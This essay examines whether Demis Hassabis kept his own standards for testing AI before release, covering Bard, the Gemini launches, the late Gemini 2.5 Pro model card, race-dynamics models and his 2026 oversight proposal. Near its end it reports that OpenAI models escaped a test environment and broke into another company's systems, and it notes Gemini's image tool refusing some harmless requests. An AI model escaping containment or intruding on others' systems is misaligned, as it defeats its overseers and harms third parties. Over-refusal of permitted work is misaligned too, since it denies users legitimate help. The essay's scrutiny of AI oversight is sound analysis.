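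Hassabis's interview with Fulterer is the best evidence on the other side. She wrote that it was now up to him and his employees to release Google's competitor to ChatGPT. He did not correct her when she asked about "your competing product". OpenAI's method relied on large amounts of data and computing power, and he said that "we build on that too". He also said that "we" were considering what the product had to be able to do before it could go public. He was not yet allowed to speak openly about it, but he indicated that it would draw on Google's huge database of facts and quote its sources.

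Hassabis was probably talking to Fulterer about Sparrow, or about a combined product that Google never released in that form. Quoting sources was the feature he wanted for Sparrow, and the "beta version" he mentioned matches what he had told Time about Sparrow. But a system that used Google's database sounds like a joint project, and he must at least have known something about the parent company's plans. The machine translation makes it harder still to know whom he meant by "we".

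The Axios interview supports this reading. Published more than three weeks after Google announced Bard, it still describes Sparrow as DeepMind's chatbot, due for release later that year, and lists Bard separately as Google's. If DeepMind had been building Bard, it would have had little reason to prepare a second chatbot for the same public. The two organisations did start working together on a large model at about this time, but that was Gemini, with Dean in charge. The Information's headline was "Alphabet’s Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI", and the mention of grudges makes it unlikely that they had just built a chatbot together.

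Hassabis endorsed a short history of DeepMind that Abram read to him. In that history, Hassabis took charge of consumer products only after the code red. He has an interest in this version because it distances him from Bard, but the evidence from 2023 also supports it.

No known email, memo or minutes show Hassabis arguing for or against releasing Bard. It is also not public whether he attended the strategy meetings in December or belonged to the group of senior leaders who approved the launch in March. Gennai said the group included people from "research", which more naturally means Google Research than DeepMind, but she gave no names.

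His remark to Mallaby about tanks on the lawn shows his mood, not what he advised anyone to do. If the date in Mallaby's book is right, he also made it after Bard had opened to the public.

### What he said in public

More is known about what Hassabis said outside the company. On 2 March, when testers were already using Bard and its public opening was less than three weeks away, he told Axios that developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them. He said they needed to be "bold and responsible" and to analyse the benefits and risks before release "every time". He also said they could put safeguards in place beforehand instead of fixing problems afterwards.

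Bard did not meet that standard. Google's own reviewers said it was not ready, and Pichai had announced that the company would use public feedback to improve it. Hassabis can't have known on 2 March what the reviewers would write later that month. But Bard's mistakes were already notorious, and he did not say that Google should wait. When Axios raised Google's scramble to release its own tools, he answered, "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics."

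He was also using Google's slogan. "Bold and responsible" was the heading of the last part of Pichai's announcement of Bard, three and a half weeks earlier. The phrase lets a company claim both virtues without saying which takes priority when they conflict, as they did in March 2023. One should not read too much into his using it, because the head of a subsidiary can hardly attack his parent company's most important product in public. He may have been blunter in private, but he still chose to say "of course" in the interview.

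He might reply that chatbots were not what worried him. He told Axios that they were still "somewhat toy demonstrations" and lacked planning, reasoning and memory. Someone who fears AGI could consistently tolerate a faulty chatbot, since a company can correct it or take it down. That is a fair defence of Google's decision to take a risk with Bard. It is less convincing as a defence of going ahead against its reviewers' advice, because the same company would have to decide when more dangerous systems were ready, and it had now practised overruling its reviewers.

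### Who should answer for Bard

Most of the blame for Bard belongs to Google. Its managers set the deadline, its head of AI governance suggested lowering a standard to save time, and its senior leaders released a product that their own reviewers had called unready. Google did reduce the risk by opening Bard gradually and adding disclaimers, and Bard was probably no worse than other chatbots at the time. Even so, Google behaved much as Hassabis had said at Asilomar that developers in a race would.

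Very little of this counts against Hassabis personally. He was in charge of neither Bard's team nor its model, and critics who cite Bard as proof that he abandoned his principles are blaming him for other people's decisions. His own chatbot, Sparrow, was never released, but this counts only slightly in his favour. He was preparing to test it on outsiders in 2023, and nobody knows whether DeepMind dropped it out of caution or because Google no longer needed two chatbots.

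Hassabis can fairly be criticised for publicly lending Google his reputation for caution while it was hurrying, and for agreeing, a month after Bard opened, to lead the merged unit that would build its models. By then he had good reason to know how Google behaved under pressure. Insurance Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg investigation is dated 20 April 2023, the day Google announced his new job.

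## Gemini's launches measured against his own standard

Gemini is a fairer test of Hassabis than Bard is, because his own unit built it. He announced the first version under his own name, and from October 2024 he also ran the public chatbot built on Gemini. The launches came after Google had begun to compete seriously, which is when his critics think he gave up his caution.

### What his words require

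Between 2017 and 2023, Hassabis asked AI developers, in broad terms, to test systems before releasing them, understand how they might affect people, and not leave the public to find the faults. He explained how he meant to apply this at Google in an interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, published on 10 July 2023, less than three months after the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain.

Patel pointed out that Hassabis had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet worked for a company that had to win in the market. Hassabis called this "a creative tension". He repeated Google's slogan, "bold and responsible", and said that being responsible meant anticipating problems instead of discovering them in hindsight. He did not promise that there would be no mistakes. His unit's safety staff also assumed there would be some, trying to foresee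 harms before a release and watching for incidents afterwards. An error in a Gemini model therefore doesn't breach his standard by itself, but it does if a reasonable test would have caught the error and Google was in too much of a hurry to run one.

The safety tests were a weak point. Hassabis told Patel that researchers had many good ideas for measuring whether a system was safe, but that these were still "theoretical and philosophical in nature". For now, he said, the best anyone could do was have people rate a system's answers. Google released Gemini five months later. If he was right, a company could run every available test and still not know much about what it was releasing. He was not very worried, because he thought the systems of 2023 were far too weak to threaten humanity.

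He also said that a product with millions of daily users gives researchers real-world feedback, and "there's no way around that". He called it the best test of any system. So by July 2023 he already held a view close to the one he gave Abram in 2026, that a company can't fully understand a system until millions have tried it. About a year before July 2023, he had told Fridman that language models were not ready for release at scale.

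Patel asked whether Google's AI had to reach some level of truthfulness before the company released it to a mass audience. Hassabis named the reliability of Google's search engine as the gold standard and said everyone in the industry was "a long, long, long way away" from it. He did not make that standard a condition for release, and Bard was already in use. DeepMind had found with Sparrow that it could make a chatbot perhaps ten times better at sticking to facts and rules, though this sometimes made it less fluent and creative, and so less useful. Hassabis wanted later systems to stick to facts and rules without those drawbacks, but he also told Patel that he was "an incredibly competitive person" and that "we want to be first to do these things".

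### Gemini 1.0 and the model Google held back

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) presented three sizes of model: Nano for phones, Pro for general use, and Ultra for the hardest tasks. Google added Pro to Bard the same day, in English, in more than 170 countries. It held Ultra back to complete "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by outside testers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

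Google's decision to release Pro while it kept testing Ultra made sense. In Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Casey Newton judged Pro to be roughly Google's answer to GPT-3.5, which had powered ChatGPT a year earlier. Millions of people had already used models that capable, so releasing another added little danger. Google claimed that Ultra, by contrast, beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 common benchmarks.

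Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024, nine weeks after announcing it (9to5Google, *Google renames Bard to Gemini, launches paid ‘Gemini Advanced’ with Ultra 1.0*, 2024). By then the company had carried out the checks, including the outside red-teaming, according to Google's *Bard becomes Gemini*. For those nine weeks Google had nothing on the market to match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, even though Google had declared its code red a year earlier. The delay is the best evidence in Hassabis's favour from any of the launches, because a company that cared only about catching up would have released Ultra in December.

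Ultra's delay is limited evidence of caution. Hassabis told Platformer that the extra testing was meant "to safety-check it, responsibility-check it", but also to see how else Google could fine-tune the model, so part of the delay was ordinary product work. Google had also already publicised Ultra's results, including a score of 90.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, before the public could use the model, which made it easier to wait.

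The safety work was nevertheless substantial. Pichai and Hassabis called it the most comprehensive for any Google model, and it covered bias and toxic language as well as research into cyber-attacks, persuasion and autonomy. A group separate from the model's developers ran tests, usually at the end of important stages of training, using material withheld from the developers. The group gave them only general findings, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests without fixing the underlying fault. This resembles the careful experiments Hassabis had been recommending, although Google has not said whether it found anything serious during the nine weeks of checks on Ultra.

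Google was less scrupulous about the video it released to promote Gemini. In it, a person talks to Gemini while drawing, holding up objects and performing tricks, and Gemini appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had shown the model still images and typed the prompts (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). When the presenter squeezes a rubber duck, Gemini seems to work out the material from the squeak, but Google had told it in writing that the duck squeaked. Google had also supplied the rules of a geography game that Gemini appears to invent, along with examples of a right and a wrong answer.

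Google admitted in the video's description that it had shortened the response times, and explained in a blog post the same day how it had made the video. Probably few of the 1.6 million people who had watched it by the time of the BBC's report had read the post. Fortune (2023) reported that on 11 December Sissie Hsiao, who ran Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" and that Google had only cut parts "for brevity". Gemini did produce the words in the video, but the video still gave a misleading impression.

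Bard's mistake about the telescope had been an accident, but somebody at Google chose to edit this video. The most likely reason is the pressure to look as good as OpenAI. But exaggerating what a model can do is a marketing fault and doesn't show that Google skipped a safety test. There is also no evidence that Hassabis was involved in the video, though it promoted a model he was introducing that day.

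In the same interview, Newton reminded Pichai of saying earlier in the year that he wouldn't mind if AI development slowed down. Pichai now found the pace "exciting", but expected moments when "we can all take a breather and catch up". Hassabis agreed, though neither said when those moments might come. He called the past year "a bit of a rocket-ship journey for the whole field" and said developers needed as much foresight as possible about unintended consequences.

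### Pictures of people

The first serious fault in a Gemini product appeared two months later. Google had added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024. By 20 February, users were posting Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and some complained that it would not draw white people even when they asked for a pope or a medieval Viking. Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

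The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and may not want everyone in a picture of footballers to look alike. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

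Google had foreseen one way its pictures might offend people and corrected for it, but failed to check whether it had overcorrected. A tester who asked for a few historical scenes would have found the problem in an afternoon. Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come back to work on AI, blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

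It is less clear whether haste was to blame. Brin didn't explain why the testing had been poor, and people looking for one kind of error can easily miss its opposite, even with plenty of time. The timing is some reason to suspect haste. Google added the feature about a week before it renamed Bard as Gemini, started charging $19.99 a month for the best version, and dropped the "Experiment" label from the website. Google seems to have wanted the feature ready for the relaunch, but nobody has produced a document or witness to confirm this.

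The episode was mostly an embarrassment. A false picture of a German soldier can offend people and mislead a few of them, but Google withdrew the feature at once. Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value and Pichai told staff that the images were "completely unacceptable", but neither fact measures harm to the public. The failure was reversible, unlike the kind Hassabis had warned about. The launch still fell short of his standard, though in a minor case, because Google left users to find a fault that it could easily have found first.

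Hassabis was only partly responsible. Another division still ran the chatbot, and Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from the underlying models. But Hassabis answered for it publicly on 26 February, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), he said "a well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly". That was a fair account of the design, but unlike Brin, he does not seem to have mentioned testing, which was the issue relevant to his own principles.

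At the same event he said that Google used to think a chatbot had to be "100 times more accurate" before its release, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond* (2024). He said the success of ChatGPT with "slightly messier systems" had changed the company's outlook. He was describing 2022 and 2023, not excusing the pictures. But he said this four days after Google had withdrawn the system that made them, and he gave no sign of thinking that the new outlook might have contributed to the failure.

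Hassabis also hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", as Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported on 28 August that Google had announced the return of pictures of people over the following days, for paying users first. The relaunch came with a new image model, red-teaming and better sets of test questions, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. The delay was more in keeping with Hassabis's standard than patching the worst cases and relaunching in March would have been.

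### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. A model card is a document in which a developer reports what a model can do, where it fails, and how the developer tested it for safety. This omission was more serious than the Nazi pictures because it concerned the tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities, although nobody made fun of the launch and no comparable fall in the share price followed.

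Google had promised to publish this sort of information. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google and other companies had agreed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose their models' abilities and limits and to be open about how they assessed risks. Google had made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and under a G7 code. The Seoul agreement let companies withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It also committed them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing their models. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the American or British government had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer directly.

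The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives this chronology. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI and is critical of Google, but its dates are specific and easy to check. In a background paper for an open letter to the company, PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of one Seoul commitment by publishing late, and the letter of another by refusing to say whether governments were involved.

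British parliamentarians took up the complaint in that letter at the end of August. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and asked for a firm timetable for future safety reports, according to TIME. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race to deploy" powerful AI if leading companies treated such promises as optional. Six months earlier, in Paris, Hassabis had made much the same argument about racing.

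Google defended the missing card by saying that the March version was experimental. It was reasonable not to write a full report on every trial version, but Google had offered this one to the public, and PauseAI describes the "preview" that replaced it in April as essentially the same model. Anyone who wanted to misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done so just as well in March. Before releasing Ultra in 2024, Google let only selected customers and experts try it, and "experimental" would have described that arrangement much better.

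A late report does not prove that the tests were late. Google said from the start that it had tested the model before release. In August a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google was keeping its Seoul commitments. The spokesperson also said that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release, although the spokesperson's statement would naturally lead readers to assume that the institute had seen it before the public did.

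That admission is more damaging than the missing card. An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous ability before release can persuade the developer to remove it. After release, people have already had access to it, though Google could still have withdrawn a model that ran on its own computers. The exemption for commercial secrets hardly helps Google here, because disclosing whether a government had tested a model would have told competitors little about how to build one.

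Nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro harmed anyone as a result. Google's internal tests may have been excellent, but for three weeks the public had to take the company's word for them. Hassabis's standard is mainly about what a developer knows before release, and the evidence on that is incomplete. But he had also told Patel that evaluating these systems "needs more than just one organization", and Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of that.

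Hassabis can't share the blame for the 2025 release as he could for the pictures, because by March 2025 he ran both the models and the chatbot, and the responsible-AI teams had moved into his unit. The release also compares poorly with Ultra's, when Google waited nine weeks for outside red-teaming despite being well behind OpenAI and under great pressure to release something. The 2025 model was much more capable, yet Google released it before the British institute had seen it. Perrigo's interview, in which Hassabis said that researchers should measure the dangers ahead of time, came out on 27 April, the day before Google first mentioned outside testers in the model card.

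### In the lead, then late

Google's position improved greatly in 2025. It released Gemini 3 that November, and the model outperformed every competitor and prompted OpenAI to declare its own code red, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Lichtenberg reported that Alphabet's shares had risen about 65 per cent by the end of 2025.

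Hassabis's remarks at Davos in January 2026 suggest that he had not become more cautious at this point. He should have if, as his critics say, he was cautious only when he was ahead. Asked how he had woken Google up, he said he was "very proud" of "getting the shipping culture going", meaning a culture of releasing products. He then praised "calculated risk, shipping things fast, and being innovative", as quoted in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). In his next sentence he said Google was also rigorous about what it released, and that he hoped it was "getting that balance right".

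This is far in tone from his warnings not to move fast and break things, though he could fairly answer that he had objected only to breaking things, not to moving fast. It also complicates the critics' theory. DeepMind's lead in 2015 was large enough for Hassabis to imagine pausing, whereas Google's lead in January 2026 was so narrow that one release from a competitor could end it. By the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese laboratories had better models than Google.

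Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to restore the lead. Google presented it at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. When Google reorganised its AI leadership on 5 August, the press described the model as months behind schedule, a slight exaggeration, since the end of June was only five weeks earlier.

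Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritize coding, which had become the basis of many other products. One of them traced the mistake to the previous summer, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google conceded that it needed to improve at coding and at agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was in testing. Postponing a launch because testing revealed a danger would meet Hassabis's standard, but the engineers did not give that as the reason.

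The engineers spoke anonymously at a time of low morale and might not have known about every safety concern, but their account is still the more convincing one. If Google had delayed the model for safety, it would have had every reason to say so, especially after critics had accused it of rushing the year before. Google never claimed to be holding 3.5 Pro back because it was dangerous, though it did release three smaller models during the delay. That could be a sign of caution, since it had also released Pro before Ultra in 2023. Technical trouble explains the delay well enough, and Hassabis deserves neither credit nor blame for it on safety grounds.

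The engineers' accounts of their working conditions are stronger evidence against him. One had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said people were pushing themselves hard "because it is a race". The same engineer said some colleagues were burning out. Hassabis had predicted at Asilomar that developers in a race would cut safety work, and exhausted staff on a deadline must be tempted to do so. None of the engineers Nolan quotes describes a test that Google dropped or shortened. In mid-July, as the second deadline passed unmet, Hassabis published his essay proposing that an outside body see every frontier model before launch.

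### New management

When Hassabis gave up daily management that August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its operations and the development of Gemini. According to Nolan, Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and did not take the title of chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that the change came amid delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper of AlphaFold had left for Anthropic the same week.

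Little supports reading this as Google removing Hassabis because his caution was slowing it down. Hassabis told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". The engineers who spoke to Nolan saw a transfer of power from London to California, which Google denied. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The engineers complained that he was absent and that Google was behind, but none said he had been holding models back.

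Kavukcuoglu put more stress on speed. According to Axios, he said the mission to build AI responsibly would not change, but his main concern was a clear path to delivering the next Gemini models. He added that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". This statement of priorities is not by itself evidence that Google would test its models less.

Kavukcuoglu was also taking over work begun under Hassabis. Google said it was already training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised the unreleased model in his handover memo, so he shares responsibility for its early development.

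## Could Google have slowed down on its own?

Hassabis defends himself against the charge that he should have held Google back by arguing that it would have done no good. If one company stops, he argues, its competitors carry on, and the lead passes to people who may take less care. He implied the same thing when he described the industry as "locked into" a race. He first had to apply the argument in March 2023, when other researchers asked the whole industry to pause.

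### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the researchers' open letter on 22 March 2023, the day after Google opened Bard to the public. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to it.

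Hassabis refused to sign, and so did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Hassabis later explained why in Mallaby's 2026 biography. He thought a six-month pause would not help, because only the signatories would stop and "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could have made things worse, since chips would go on improving while AI research stood still.

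His point about who would stop was a sound objection to a voluntary pause, though the signatories had partly answered it by calling on governments. The objection matters less if the developers who refuse are far behind, since one that is a year behind the leaders cannot overtake them during a six-month pause. Hassabis told Mallaby that the situation was not hopeless, since the race had "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other". A group that small had a better chance than most of reaching an agreement, and he was one of the few people who could have called the others. There seems to be no record of his proposing an agreement that spring.

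The worry about China has become more serious since then. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the surprise in July 2026 when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model almost as good as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month pause that China didn't join would be much riskier for American companies now than in 2023, when Hassabis made his decision.

He was right about monitoring, and the problem remained three years later. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", among them Amodei and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to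 help build those tools in case a slowdown became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

But monitoring is a problem for an agreement, in which each company has to trust that the others have stopped. A company that pauses alone to finish its safety work does not need to inspect anybody. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the letter, but it has little bearing on what Google could have done on its own.

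To make his point about chips, Hassabis imagined "a ten-year moratorium" instead of the six months in the letter. By the end of it, he said, a "programming prodigy in his parents' garage" would have the computing power of a data centre at home, and the race would restart with "random actors" in it. This is a serious danger over ten years, but chips improve only a little in six months, and hardly anyone working at home would have caught up with Google in that time.

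The objection also applies to the CERN for AGI that Hassabis says he would have preferred. That project might have taken one or two decades longer, and chips would have improved throughout. Unlike in a pause, its scientists would have kept working and stayed ahead of the prodigy, but he would have had the same computer. If cheap computing power makes a long pause dangerous, it also makes a long, careful project dangerous, unless somebody controls who can buy the chips.

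Mallaby thought Hassabis had a point, and counted the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to sign as an indirect endorsement. But it was hardly an endorsement, because although both men thought a voluntary pause would fail, Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to demand something much stronger. He expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and wanted governments to ban frontier development and be ready to bomb data centres that defied the ban.

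In late May 2023 Hassabis did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction that Patel later asked him about, though it committed nobody to anything. He told Mallaby he had signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. In the same conversation he criticised Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for assuming that developers would build AI safely because a safe way existed. Even if LeCun built it correctly, Hassabis asked, "what's to stop half the world building it the wrong way"?

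Hassabis's argument against pausing alone also counts against his own strategy. One of his reasons for competing is that a careful company at the front can influence how AGI turns out. But if half the world can still build AGI the wrong way after one company has built it correctly, winning the race does not make anyone safe either.

### The arithmetic of a race

Nearly ten years before the pause letter, three Oxford researchers had put the argument about acting alone into mathematical form. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works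 with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winning team with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

The remaining factor is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, it does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

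Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

safety of the leader = lead ÷ enmity

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20 per cent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40 per cent chance of a success it values half as much as its own. That is equivalent to a 20 per cent chance of its own success, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader took any more care, the second team would have a reason to overtake.

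| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Hassabis's defence holds in this model if the leader is only a little more careful than it would be at equilibrium. If the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The more careful team then loses, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to about 70 per cent.

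A bigger sacrifice has the opposite effect. If there are only two teams and the leader insists on complete precautions whatever its rival does, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader still loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. This result is not an equilibrium, and a real company would be strongly tempted to break such a promise. But it shows that giving up the lead need not make a disaster more likely, although the defence usually equates the two.

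Google was behind OpenAI in March 2023, and in the model a team that is behind makes the race safer by dropping out, because the leader's safety depends on its distance from its nearest rival. If the team 0.2 behind withdraws and the next one is 0.4 behind, the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues found more generally that when the teams know one another's capabilities, every additional team increases the danger.

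Hassabis could answer that OpenAI would have used a larger lead to go faster, or that Google takes more care than OpenAI would at the same distance from its rivals. Either might be true, but the model can't test them because, in it, all teams weigh success and disaster in the same way. His defence would then depend on Google being more careful than its competitors, and Google's record with Gemini 2.5 Pro gives only limited support for that.

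Nick Bostrom, who developed the model with two co-authors, explained its central idea on a panel with Hassabis at Asilomar in January 2017. He said that the speed of AI research is hard to change, so the best option may be to make sure that whoever gets there first has enough of a lead to "slow down for a few months", according to the Trustless Computing Association's rough transcript. DeepMind may have had such a lead at the time, when Hassabis thought there was nothing dangerous enough to slow down for, but it no longer had one by 2023.

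The table also shows that lower enmity, like a larger lead, lets a team take more precautions. A team with the same lead of 0.2 can take complete precautions if the enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity. Hassabis remembered the years when most people in the field were good friends, and by Mallaby's account he responded to ChatGPT by declaring war. If the model is even roughly right, the loss of those friendships mattered for safety as well as for his enjoyment of the work.

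The three researchers were also surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and about 67 per cent if both teams know both. Public leaderboards, which Hassabis was pleased to see Google top again, provide that kind of knowledge.

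### What the model leaves out

The model is very simple, as its authors acknowledged. In it, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and nobody is uncertain about how safe a project is. The teams choose once and can't adjust to one another as the race goes on. The race has one finishing line and one prize. Real companies sell products along the way and can raise their capability by buying chips or hiring people. They also negotiate with one another and answer to governments. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate an argument, and nobody can measure Google's lead or OpenAI's enmity on these scales.

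Later researchers have filled some of the gaps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Meanwhile, safety research raises the level of capability that the firms can handle safely. If two equally advanced firms are not too far above that level, it can be in both firms' interest to pause until safety catches up. If they are further above it, they race. For some levels of risk, racing together and slowing down together are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

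This result weakens the claim that a race was inevitable, but it does not help a firm that pauses while its rival speeds ahead. If each firm will pause only when it expects the other to, an executive who publicly dismisses a pause makes the race slightly more likely. Hassabis's refusal to sign the letter may have had this small effect, as may Altman's and Amodei's.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the simplest version of its model, in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. When the greatest risk from unsafe work is below about 52 per cent, the only stable outcome is for everyone to work unsafely. Above about 92 per cent, only safe work is stable, and between those levels either outcome can be stable. Google lowered its own standards for Bard after falling behind, which fits the finding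 in the paper's title.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It treats the contest between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The model defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. This result follows easily because the formula measures only relative power. Anyone who also cares about surviving an accident would have to weigh that risk against the loss of relative power.

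*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the accident and finds that it still deters no one. A catastrophe would harm every player equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares racing with letting a rival race. This is the most rigorous form of the argument that "someone else would do it anyway". The paper also complicates Hassabis's question about monitoring. Inspections would slow the race during development, but they could make its last stage less stable, when one player might try to break away.

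### Slower, if everyone agrees

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace", even slower than his own forecast of five to ten years to AGI, so that society could get it right. "But that would require some coordination," he added. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei, who expected AGI within a year or two, then said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told him he could just slow down.

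Amodei said he couldn't, because rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said with Hassabis beside him, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". This implied that the rivalry between companies, which Hassabis often blames for the race, was easier to resolve than the rivalry between countries. It also suggested a way around Hassabis's worry about chips, because a government that restricts who can buy them can stop outsiders from catching up during a pause.

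At the time of the pause letter in March 2023, Hassabis had rejected a general slowdown as useless or harmful. Now he would welcome one if others joined, but he still did not offer to slow Google first.

Six months later, on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that might do the coordinating, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which the brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision, and AI companies would pay for it. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, and it would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models counted as "Frontier-class". Its staff would test those models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.

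At first companies would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Under that wording, a company that handed over its model three days before launch would arguably have complied. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, from any country, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

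This plan answers two of his objections to the pause letter. A permanent body with its own testers could do some of the monitoring, and the rules would cover all the leading companies at once, including Chinese ones that wanted American customers. Hassabis told Axios that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and wanted the body running by the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) linked the proposal to "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international agreement. Hassabis's plan was much more modest and treated a slowdown as a last resort.

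The slowdown is also the vaguest part. Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate one "if deemed necessary", without naming who would decide, what would trigger it or what would happen to a company that refused. The tests would take place before release, but some of the worst dangers may arise even earlier. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reported that one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

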